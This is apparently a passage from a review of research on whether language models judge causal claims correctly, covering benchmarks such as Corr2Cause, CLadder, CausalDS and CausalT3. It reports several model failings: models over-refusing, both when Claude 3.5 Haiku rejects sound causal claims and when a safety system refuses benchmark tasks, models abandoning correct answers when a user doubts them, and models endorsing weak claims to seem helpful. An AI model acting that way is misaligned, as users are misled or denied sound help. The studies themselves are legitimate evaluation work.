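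The first three tasks had three labels each, so random guessing would score about 0.33 or slightly less. The prompted models did no better than random guessing on certainty and generality. They received the same instructions and examples as the annotators, but the researchers tried no other prompts. A program also extracted each label from the model's written answer, which may have introduced further errors. All three models are now long out of date.

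A fine-tuned model received both texts together only in the generality task. For causality and certainty, it labelled each text separately, as in the press-release count. Wührl and colleagues ran their causality classifier on 35,150 pairs of findings from papers and news. By its labels, the vast majority of stories kept the original relationship, whereas the human labels had suggested far more change. The larger collection may have contained more near-copies, which the researchers had removed from the annotated set. Noise in the human labels may also have exaggerated the amount of change. Or the classifier may have made the same mistakes on both texts and so missed real changes.

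### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of recent models on Wright and Augenstein's pairs or on any similar set of causal exaggerations. The closest test concerns certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed a way to measure whether models change a text's certainty when rewriting it. They had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit scientific findings to make them more or less certain, with as few other changes as possible. A third set kept the certainty the same.

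Scoring each text separately worked badly. SciBERT models, including one trained on Wührl and colleagues' certainty labels, detected decreases but mostly missed increases, because many original sentences already scored close to the maximum. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. GPT-5.4 nano, a small general-purpose model, often gave both versions identical scores.

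Showing a model both texts worked much better. The researchers asked which text was more certain, then asked again with the order reversed, and accepted an answer only if it was the same both times. The table shows how many pairs out of 100 each model judged correctly.

| Model | Certainty lowered | Certainty raised | Certainty unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52 | 69 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88 | 80 | 73 |
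| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning before answering | 99 | 91 | 62 |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini better at finding changes but worse at recognizing that nothing had changed. It tended to overanalyse trivial differences, such as "may serve" versus "could function as". For 25 of the 100 unchanged pairs, it gave conflicting answers when the order of the two texts changed. The final method treats such conflicts as ties, which would leave 13 false alarms, nine of them for raised certainty. If 100 of 1,000 summaries raised the certainty of their source and the rest left it unchanged, the model would, at these rates, correctly flag 91 and wrongly flag 81.

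People also find the task hard. When 129 participants compared pairs of texts, they agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25). GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's opinion better than a typical participant did. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the participants' average, compared with 0.34 between a typical participant's answers and the average of the others.

Fine-tuned models performed best in 2024. Belem and colleagues attribute the change since then to newer models and to comparing texts directly. Both explanations are plausible, but the results may not hold for causal claims. Many of the edits added or removed words like "definitely" and "may". A model could spot these edits but miss the change from "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" to "coffee prevents strokes", because both sentences sound equally sure.

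*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) made a different comparison, checking whether claims in the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers went beyond the evidence later in the same paper. Eight language models, sometimes with access to the paper's peer reviews, rated each claim's overstatement from 0 to 1, and their average served as the correct answer. A fine-tuned model again did better, with an eight-billion-parameter model scoring 0.58 and GPT-5 mini 0.49 on a measure of agreement where 1 means identical ratings. But the fine-tuned model had trained on ratings from the same eight models, so it may partly have learned their rating patterns. Humans checked only 30 claims.

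Clinical trials offer another comparison, between the outcome that researchers planned to measure and the one they reported. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, asked small open models whether the two matched. A vote among three models had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for fine-tuned BERT models in earlier work. The earlier data contained duplicates, however, which may have made the task easier. The prompt again affected the results, as Llama 3 8B found 58% of true matches at first but only 33% after being told to reject partial matches.

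### Which part of the paper to compare with

Even when a comparison is made without error, its result depends on the choice of source text. The Cardiff coders compared each release with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion, whereas the 2020 count used only the conclusion of the abstract. If an abstract says "associated with" and the discussion says "coffee prevents strokes", a causal headline is faithful by the first method but exaggerated by the second.

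Abstracts may more often overstate a paper's main claim than understate it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate how strongly different sections of a paper state its main claim. Except in the social sciences and humanities, the discussion tended to be more cautious than the abstract or the conclusions. A press release that copies a bold abstract will pass any check against that abstract, even if the paper's discussion is more cautious.

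## Formal benchmarks of causal reasoning

Judgments about whether evidence justifies a causal claim are hard to test on real studies, because experts often disagree about the answer. Formal benchmarks instead describe small invented systems whose causes the researchers chose, so a program can compute the right answer.

In 2023, language models did barely better than chance on one of the best-known benchmarks. By 2025, models that reason at length before answering did much better when the prompt explained the method. The 2026 tests involve agents that analyse data or run experiments, and the newest models still fail many of the hardest tasks. None of these benchmarks requires a model to read a scientific paper, so they provide only indirect evidence of how models handle real prose.

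### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow from cause to effect. Two arrows can connect three variables in three ways:

- Chain (A → C → B): late coffee causes a short night, which causes tiredness the next day.
- Fork (A ← C → B): smoking makes people drink more coffee and also raises their risk of stroke. Here C is a confounder.
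- Collider (A → C ← B): late coffee and a noisy street both cause bad sleep.

In a chain or a fork, A and B correlate, but the correlation disappears among people with the same value of C. If smoking were the only link between coffee and stroke, coffee drinkers who smoke would have no more strokes than other smokers.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it can make them correlated even if they are otherwise independent. Suppose that 200 of 400 people drink late coffee, and that half of the coffee drinkers and half of the others live on a noisy street. Coffee and noise are then independent. Suppose also that people sleep badly only if they drink late coffee, live on a noisy street, or both. Of the 300 people who sleep badly, 200 drink coffee, and half of those live on a noisy street, while all 100 of the others do. A study that enrolled only bad sleepers would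 therefore find that coffee drinkers are less likely to live on a noisy street, although neither coffee nor noise affects the other.

A rule called d-separation extends this to larger graphs. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the set includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. A collider on the path also blocks it, unless the set includes the collider or one of its direct or indirect effects. Two variables are independent given the set if every path between them is blocked.

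Different graphs can produce the same correlations. For the chain A → C → B, the probability of any combination of values is P(a) · P(c|a) · P(b|c). Since P(a) · P(c|a) = P(c) · P(a|c), this equals P(c) · P(a|c) · P(b|c), which is the formula for the fork. The same step turns the fork into the reversed chain, A ← C ← B. Any data that fit one of these three graphs fit the other two equally well, however large the sample. The collider has a different formula, P(a) · P(b) · P(c|a, b), so data can distinguish it from the other three.

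### A worked example

Suppose A, B and C are the only variables in a system. A and B each correlate with C, and they are independent of each other but become dependent given C. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

1. A and B are independent, so no arrow joins them. Each correlates with C, so each must have an arrow to or from C.
2. The two arrows can form a chain in either direction, a fork or a collider.
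3. Both chains and the fork would make A and B correlate. Only the collider leaves them independent, so the graph is A → C ← B, and the answer is yes.

The dependence between A and B given C fits this answer, since conditioning on a collider produces such dependence. The argument also assumes that no two effects cancel exactly, because that could make A and B look independent when they are not.

If A and B are also correlated, whether or not C is held fixed, then every pair of variables has a direct link. There are six ways to give the three links directions without creating a loop, and all six fit these correlations. A causes C in three of them and C causes A in the other three, so we can't infer that A causes C. We also can't infer that any particular variable is a common cause or a common effect of the other two.

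The first answer also depends on there being no hidden causes. If one unmeasured factor influenced A and C, and another influenced B and C, the same pattern would appear even if A had no effect on C. Researchers studying coffee and stroke can rarely rule out such factors, so this kind of reasoning will seldom prove a causal claim in a real paper.

### Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called Corr2Cause in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* They generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations, and described each group's correlations and independences in words. Each of the 207,972 items adds a hypothesis, such as "A directly causes B". The correct answer is "yes" only if the hypothesis holds in every graph in the group, which is true for about 19% of items. The variables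 are letters, so knowledge about topics such as coffee or smoking can't help.

None of the 17 models tested did well. The best F1 score was 0.33, from a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 scored 0.29, and one version of GPT-3 scored 0.26 by answering "yes" to every question. GPT-4's accuracy was 65%, while always answering "no" would have reached 85%.

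Fine-tuned models scored well on the original test but much worse when Jin and colleagues changed the wording or the variable names. After training on about 206,000 items, a version of RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.95. This fell to 0.55 when they reworded the hypotheses, and to 0.68 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z. For one version of GPT-2, renaming cut the score from 0.94 to 0.32. Neither change affects the causal logic, so the models' high scores had depended heavily on the wording and variable names.

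Scores rose quickly in 2025. *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) had the open model Qwen3-32B convert the correlations into a graph before answering. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering. The first version of its prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for working out a causal graph from correlations. The second split the algorithm into four prompts and passed each result to the next.

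| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Always "yes") | | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | Question only | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | Question only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | Graph first | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm in one prompt | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| o3-mini | Algorithm in one prompt | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm in four prompts | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
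| o3-mini | Algorithm in four prompts | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The prompts account for part of the improvement. Qwen3-32B, also a reasoning model, scored little more than GPT-4 when it received only the question. The higher scores therefore measure how well a model carries out a given procedure, which is easier than recognizing that the procedure is needed. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also kept the original letters and wording, so it's unclear whether renaming the variables would affect these models.

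Their four-step version shows where the remaining errors occur. o3-mini was almost perfect at finding which variables are directly linked (F1 of 1.00) and at spotting colliders (0.99). It scored 0.95 on finding the direction of the other arrows and 0.84 on the last step, deciding whether the hypothesis holds in every remaining graph. That step is closest to a warrant judgment because it requires checking whether another explanation also fits the facts.

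Corr2Cause scores are limited evidence of how well a model distinguishes causal from correlational claims when reading. A model with a low score may still know the difference between "associated with" and "causes", just as a person could fail a six-variable puzzle and still know that one questionnaire can't prove that coffee prevents stroke. A high score may not carry over to research abstracts, because Corr2Cause lists every correlation and independence and rules out hidden variables, whereas an abstract typically reports one or two associations and leaves readers to consider what the researchers failed to measure.

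### Pearl's three levels and CLadder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The invented figures below illustrate the difference for a group of 1,000 people, half of whom smoke. The smokers are much more likely to drink coffee.

| Share who had a stroke | Coffee | No coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 10% (40 of 400) | 12% (12 of 100) |
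| Non-smokers | 2% (2 of 100) | 4% (16 of 400) |
| Everyone | 8.4% (42 of 500) | 5.6% (28 of 500) |

A question about association is whether coffee drinkers have more strokes. They do, at 8.4% against 5.6%.

Questions about intervention concern what would happen if, for example, everyone drank coffee. Pearl writes the probability of a stroke in that case as P(stroke | do(coffee)). If smoking is the only confounder, averaging the two groups' rates with the earlier formula gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% with coffee and 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8% without it. Coffee lowers the risk even though coffee drinkers have more strokes, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

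A counterfactual question is whether a particular smoker who drank coffee and had a stroke would have avoided it without the coffee. The table can't settle this, because its rates of 10% and 12% fit two possibilities with opposite answers. Perhaps coffee prevents a few strokes in smokers and never causes any, in which case this smoker would certainly have had the stroke anyway. Or perhaps it causes every stroke among the smokers who drink it and prevents slightly more in other smokers, in which case this smoker would certainly have avoided the stroke.

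A correlational claim belongs to the first level and a causal claim to the second. "Coffee saved my father from a stroke" belongs to the third, and even a perfect randomized trial would not normally prove it.

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, covers all three levels. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), researchers generated its roughly 10,000 questions from causal graphs and put them into words. The questions were difficult for the models of the time, and the researchers proposed CausalCoT, a prompt that takes a model through the formal steps. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) notes that the questions come from a fixed set of graph patterns and include the probabilities needed for the answer.

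CLadder therefore tests whether a model applies the right formula when given the graph and the numbers. Haber and colleagues found that published papers seldom provide both. If a paper reported only the bottom row of the table above, the main task would be to notice that smoking was missing, which CLadder doesn't test.

### Similar wording, opposite answers

A model might do well on causal questions by matching words instead of considering causes. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) designed *CausalFlip* to make that strategy fail. They wrote pairs of questions that concern the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answer is "no" when the question is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and "yes" when it is whether the monsoon causes both. They put one question from each pair in the training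 data and the other in the test, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would usually be wrong.

They tested a single small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters.

| Training | Forks | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| Answers and reasoning | 89% | 69% | 86% |
| Reasoning gradually removed | 90% | 76% | 85% |

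Training on written reasoning helped a great deal, while training on answers alone hardly helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning steps made the model rely more on causal structure. But part of the gain may simply come from the model remembering how events were related in training. The reasoning for a training question describes how its three events are related, for example that there is no causal path from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and the test question concerns the same three events.

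The models were also sensitive to irrelevant text. When the researchers inserted an unrelated passage before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model trained on full reasoning and 9 points for the one whose reasoning was gradually removed.

CausalFlip is closer to ordinary language than Corr2Cause, but its questions include no evidence, so a model must already know, for example, that monsoons cause traffic jams. The benchmark can show whether a small model confuses two similar questions about familiar events, but not whether it would notice that a study of umbrella sales lacked data on the weather. The results are also weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger than the models tested.

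*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tests models on real sentences from 3,008 school exam questions. Each question has an assertion and a reason, and the model must decide whether the reason explains the assertion. For example, the cerebellum coordinates movement and the medulla controls coughing, but the second fact doesn't explain the first.

They tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When both statements were true, the smallest Llama model accepted only 12% of the correct explanations and rejected 87% of the incorrect ones. The 70-billion-parameter version accepted 85% and rejected 64%, so the larger model was better overall but more easily persuaded. The best models levelled off at a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.55. This measure uses all four counts of right and wrong answers:

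MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A value of 1 means that every answer is right, and 0 means that the model does no better than chance.

The models tended to accept pairs of statements with similar wording and meaning. The incorrect explanations Qwen3-14B accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use similarity as a substitute for causation.

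That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The difference is less than half a standard deviation, and similarity is a useful clue in this test, since correct explanations had an average similarity of about 0.586 and incorrect ones 0.555. The finding is also a correlation, and pairs that are close in meaning may be harder for other reasons, such as belonging to the same narrow topic. A better test would be to rewrite the same pairs with more or less overlap and check whether the answers change.

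CLEAR-3K uses the most natural prose of these benchmarks. A model that relies on word overlap could misread papers, because "coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" and "coffee prevents stroke" share most of their content. However, an explanation is not always a cause, and a quarter of the questions are about mathematics, where the reason might be a theorem about angles. The questions also concern established facts, so a model can answer correctly by knowing the subject, without weighing a study's results.

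### From descriptions to data

In CausalPitfalls, the evidence is a table of data. For *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated 75 datasets with over 500 rows each, covering 15 common problems in causal analysis. These include Simpson's paradox and Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases look connected because the data include only hospital patients. Being in hospital is a collider, like bad sleep in the earlier example.

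Ten models answered questions either directly from the data or after writing code to analyse the data. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, earning 41% of the available points when answering directly and 43% when using code. On confounding and selection problems, using code raised its score from 41% to 62%.

Hints raised scores substantially. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Without code, o4-mini scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. People who ask a chatbot about a study are more likely to ask the hard version, since they may not know what the researchers should have adjusted for.

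These scores are points earned under a grading guide, not the share of correct conclusions. Answers earned points for steps such as recognizing the confounder and reporting the effect in each subgroup, so a correct but brief answer could lose points. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on 150 answers its scores differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

In a smaller experiment, Du and colleagues changed only the name of a drink in a dataset. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was good for people and "UltraSugar" bad for them, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases. The experiment was small and used older models, but it suggests that a model may misjudge a paper's claim as well supported just because the claim is plausible.

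CausalPitfalls can show whether a model avoids well-known mistakes when it has the raw data. A model reading an abstract usually has only the authors' summary, so even if it could analyse data perfectly, it would need to infer from a few sentences which mistakes they might have made.

### Agents with data and experiments

Researchers have tested the newest models on harder benchmarks. In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues give an agent a short story about an invented system, tables of simulated data and tools to analyse them. In one story, farmers irrigate their land partly because of a subsidy. The soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. In some tasks the agent must estimate the size of an effect, and in others it must judge whether the available data can determine it.

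Twelve agents took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200, three times each. The table gives the pass rates of six of the agents on questions with a definite right or wrong answer.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard exam, right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% | 81% |
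| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% | 32% |

Claude's score on the realistic exam is low partly because its safety system refused some tasks. The researchers removed stories that triggered these refusals before they wrote the hard exam, so Claude's scores on the two exams are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rates, but GLM 5.3 came first overall on the hard exam because it estimated effects more accurately from noisy measurements.

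Every model could work out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they judged whether the data could answer the question. Even models that solved nearly all the answerable problems often gave an answer when they should have withheld one. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when it could not. Models usually made this error because the story contained an instrument, something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it, like the farmers' subsidy or the genetic variants in the coffee study. An instrument can help estimate the effect, but without further assumptions it isn't enough to determine the average effect in the whole population.

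The agents extracted near-perfect causal graphs from paragraphs of ordinary English, which is encouraging evidence of their ability to read causal claims. But another language model wrote those paragraphs to match a graph, and an automated check confirmed the match. The paragraphs even mention the unmeasured causes. Models did much worse on the real papers that Saklad and colleagues collected, which are longer and less explicit.

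*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run experiments. In the repair part of its benchmark, ACED-Bench, an agent has 15 experiments to find a fix for a system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. It can change about 25 controls. The observed correlations are often misleading. In some systems the record leaves out certain cases, and in others a control that looks harmful is the fix. To pass, the agent must recommend a fix that recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause correctly.

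GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. No model fixed more than 6% of systems that had two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra usually tested the right control in the right direction, but it often failed to find the right dose or a necessary second control. Agents were also limited by memory, because they normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

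A simple script did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra at finding fixes, though not at explaining them. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them, fixing about half the systems. Correlations can therefore help in choosing what to test, even when they don't justify a conclusion.

Models did far better when the question specified what to compare. On simple questions, including whether one named variable affects another, nine of 17 models were right at least 96% of the time with at least one agent design. The models also ranked differently on the two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the top on questions but near the bottom on repairs, while GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 62% on the questions with one design. Success at one causal task is therefore weak evidence of success at another, even within the same benchmark.

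ACED-Bench resembles reading the least of these benchmarks. An agent that doubts a correlation can run an experiment, whereas someone reading about coffee and stroke must judge the evidence the authors chose to publish. A low repair score may reflect a poor search for the right dose rather than confusion between correlation and causation. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in these artificial systems as evidence that a model is ready for real scientific work.

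### Are language models "causal parrots"?

A model can answer "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" correctly because it has read the answer thousands of times. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) bases a general criticism on this, which Jin and colleagues summarize as the claim that language models recite causal knowledge from their training data. If so, models should fail whenever their training data doesn't contain the answer, and the 2023 Corr2Cause results fit that prediction well.

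Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence on the other side. They found that models could identify causal relationships from variable names alone and did so better than established statistical methods, according to Du and colleagues. This shows that recalled knowledge is useful, but not that models reason about causes.

Causal reasoning should draw on background knowledge because correlations often can't distinguish a chain from a fork, no matter how much data there is. Someone who knows that coffee can't change a person's age can rule out some of the possible causal graphs. Epidemiologists use the same kind of knowledge to decide which confounders to measure. Without it, a reader could hardly judge any observational study.

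But high scores that depend on recall can be misleading. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, asked models to reconstruct the Asia network, a textbook example with eight variables about smoking, travel and lung disease. The models received the variables' names or descriptions but no data. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly perfect, but they may have remembered the graph because it is well known, and the fullest descriptions revealed part of it. Weaker models claimed too many causal links. Several drew a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness, although in this network smoking affects breathlessness only through disease.

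Later results are evidence against the view that models can only recite facts about the world. Corr2Cause uses letters as variables, so models have no causal facts about them to recall, yet o3-mini solved most of the puzzles once it had the algorithm. The systems in CausalDS are newly generated, and changing the story and variable names had little effect on the results. One could object that the models are now reciting procedures instead of facts, which is partly true of Corr2Cause, where the prompt supplied the procedure. But most trained analysts also work by applying known methods to new cases.

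Recalled knowledge is most dangerous when it conflicts with the evidence, as it did for "UltraSugar". ACED-Bench makes such conflicts common by randomly assigning causal roles to realistic controls, so an agent has to test its expectations.

A model's recall should not affect labelling or faithful rewriting, but it can improve judgments of whether a claim is warranted. If a new paper states that coffee causes stroke, a model can use what it recalls of the genetic study of coffee as a further reason to doubt the claim.

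## Judging whether the evidence described supports a causal claim

Readers of a real study must decide from a written description of its results whether to accept a causal conclusion, reject it or wait for better evidence. Language models often accept weak causal claims when asked to act on them or find support for them, and some models reject sound claims, especially when asked to look for faults.

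A test of whether a model can judge the evidence for causal claims needs both sound and unsound claims. A program that always answered "this could be confounded" would look perfectly careful on a set of bad studies, even though it would be useless for judging good trials. Several published tests include only one kind of claim.

### Academic questions and practical ones

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) presents six scenarios about organizations that adopt generative AI. In each, two things are correlated, but the evidence does not show that one causes the other. In one scenario, consultants spent 40% less time writing reports after their firm introduced AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time.

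Each scenario had two prompts. The academic one asked whether the data showed a causal effect, and the practical one asked for management advice. Four models answered every prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation, which gave 480 answers. Claude Opus 4.7, itself one of the four, scored them all:

- 0: treats the correlation as causal
- 1: adds only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully"
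- 2: names a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder
- 3: also explains what is missing, such as a control group

Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as cautious. In a second run of the practical prompts, Okumura followed each answer with a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, practical | Cautious after the request (second run) | Incautious answers that became cautious |
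|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% | 45 of 49 (91.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% | 49 of 50 (98.0%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% | 52 of 52 (100%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 40 of 56 (71.4%) |

Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious, but that a tendency to be helpful suppresses their caution when a user wants a recommendation.

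### Suppression or inability?

The paper's methods section describes the statistical content of the two sets of prompts as identical, but its appendix shows that five of the six practical prompts contained no data. In one, the user says only that a supervisor wants the whole department to adopt generative AI, and asks how to draw up a plan. Since every answer came from a new conversation, the model was never given the correlation it was supposed to question for those five prompts. Okumura left the figures out on purpose, reasoning that repeating them would change the information as well as the framing, but leaving them out also changes the information.

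Nearly all the cautious practical answers came from the one scenario that included its figure, the 40% saving in report-writing time. In that scenario, 34 of 40 answers were cautious, compared with 1 of 200 in the other five. Okumura attributes the difference to the prompt, which was an open question ("How should we judge this?"), while the others were requests for a plan or a pitch. The missing data in the other five scenarios could explain the difference just as well, and one scenario isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

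The result for those five scenarios still matters to users. One prompt asked how to present the benefits of AI so that an investment committee would approve it. A careful adviser might have asked whether anyone had shown those benefits, but the models almost never raised specific doubts. However, failing to ask for evidence is different from failing to point out that a correlation in the prompt is weak.

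The academic prompts also indicated what to look for, since they called for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", the same phrase used in the request to reconsider. The models were therefore cautious mainly when the prompt mentioned causation. Their second answers do show that they can identify problems such as confounders and reverse causation without being given them, since the request named no particular problem. But all six scenarios called for doubt, so a model that raises such objections to any study, good or bad, would have scored just as well.

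The scoring is probably a smaller problem than the prompts. Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the model's scores and agreed with it on 90% of them (kappa = 0.79), although all 50 were practical answers from Opus 4.7. Sixty answers to six prompts are not sixty independent observations, so the very small p-values are weak evidence about other scenarios. The prompts were also all in Japanese and about AI in organizations.

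### What happens when a user asks a model to think again

When a model changes its answer, that does not prove it could already identify the right one. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested this with CausalT3, a set of 454 short scenarios grouped by Pearl's three levels. In the intervention scenarios, models classified a causal argument as valid or flawed. After every answer, right or wrong, they received a message expressing suspicion that the answer was wrong and asking them to reconsider.

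| Model | Accuracy at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 13% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 38% | 33% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 75% | 100% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 76% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 21% | 100% | 87% |

Models that gave way typically accepted a flawed claim they had correctly rejected. The two Claude models finished with scores far below the 50% expected from random guessing, while GPT-3.5 finished well above its starting score. Ordinary social pressure had much less effect. Most models kept their answers when a user merely said that the conclusion seemed obvious and that colleagues agreed.

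Okumura's request was milder, since it named a topic without suggesting that the answer was wrong, and the models were newer and may be more stable. Testing this would require making the same request after a model had correctly accepted a sound claim, such as one from a large randomized trial. If the model then withdrew its support, its "recovered" caution would be partly a reaction to the request.

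Research on models' internal states provides some support for the idea of suppression. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) paired each piece of evidence with two causal questions. For example, if two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group adopted a new programme, that supports comparing their later sixth-grade results but is irrelevant to their ninth-grade results. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave its highest score to the right answer for both questions in only 4 of 49 pairs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations got both questions right in 21 pairs.

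The model therefore contained information that its answers did not reflect, although the classifier still failed on more than half the pairs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found a wider gap in open models with up to 72 billion parameters (about 97% against roughly chance), but it used only 80 formal questions whose evidence contradicted common sense. Wrong answers can evidently come from either suppression or inability, but neither study included models like the four that Okumura tested.

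### Rejecting sound claims

The simplest part of CausalT3 has both valid and invalid claims, so it can detect excessive doubt.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims, including the claim that striking a match caused it to light. Its stated reason was that oxygen and the chemicals in the match head were also necessary. This reflects an unusually strict definition of a cause, which almost nothing would meet, rather than doubt about the evidence. If asked about a well-run coffee trial, the model might also deny that coffee was "the" cause of fewer strokes because diet matters too.

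It's unclear whether the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from that model or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later one. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from the same research group, reports the same numbers for Sonnet 4.5.

Some CausalT3 claims can't be settled from the information given, so the right response is to withhold judgment. In one, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. Whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed the button depends on whether anything else could have turned it on. Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" to 92% of the questions in this part and calls this paralysis. But another table in the paper lists the model as hedging excessively in 15% of cases and answering correctly in 59.5%. These add up to only 74.5%, so the figures can't all be right, and they are poor evidence that newer models hedge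 too much.

### Naming a flaw and ignoring it

A model can also spot the problem with a claim and still endorse the claim. Geng and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 cases with known flaws. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then didn't account for it in their final answer. With the coffee questionnaire, such a model might explain that healthy habits could account for the difference and then conclude that coffee probably prevents strokes. A user who looked only for words like "confounding" would miss this error.

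Models look much better on another part of the same benchmark. On 1,360 cases in which a correlation makes a false causal claim tempting, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-5.2 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5%. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate of ignored flaws in the other test, at 55%. Geng and colleagues built the two sets for different purposes and scored them differently. They counted accepted claims in this one and checked the answer against the model's own diagnosis in the other. A single acceptance rate for causal claims in general would therefore mean little, even for one model on one benchmark.

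### Data that show no effect

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, borrowed an experiment from psychology. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, stating for each patient whether they took a medicine and whether they recovered. The usual measure of the link is

ΔP = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine)

and it was zero in every list. In the list printed in the paper, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not, so ΔP = 13/26 − 3/6 = 0.

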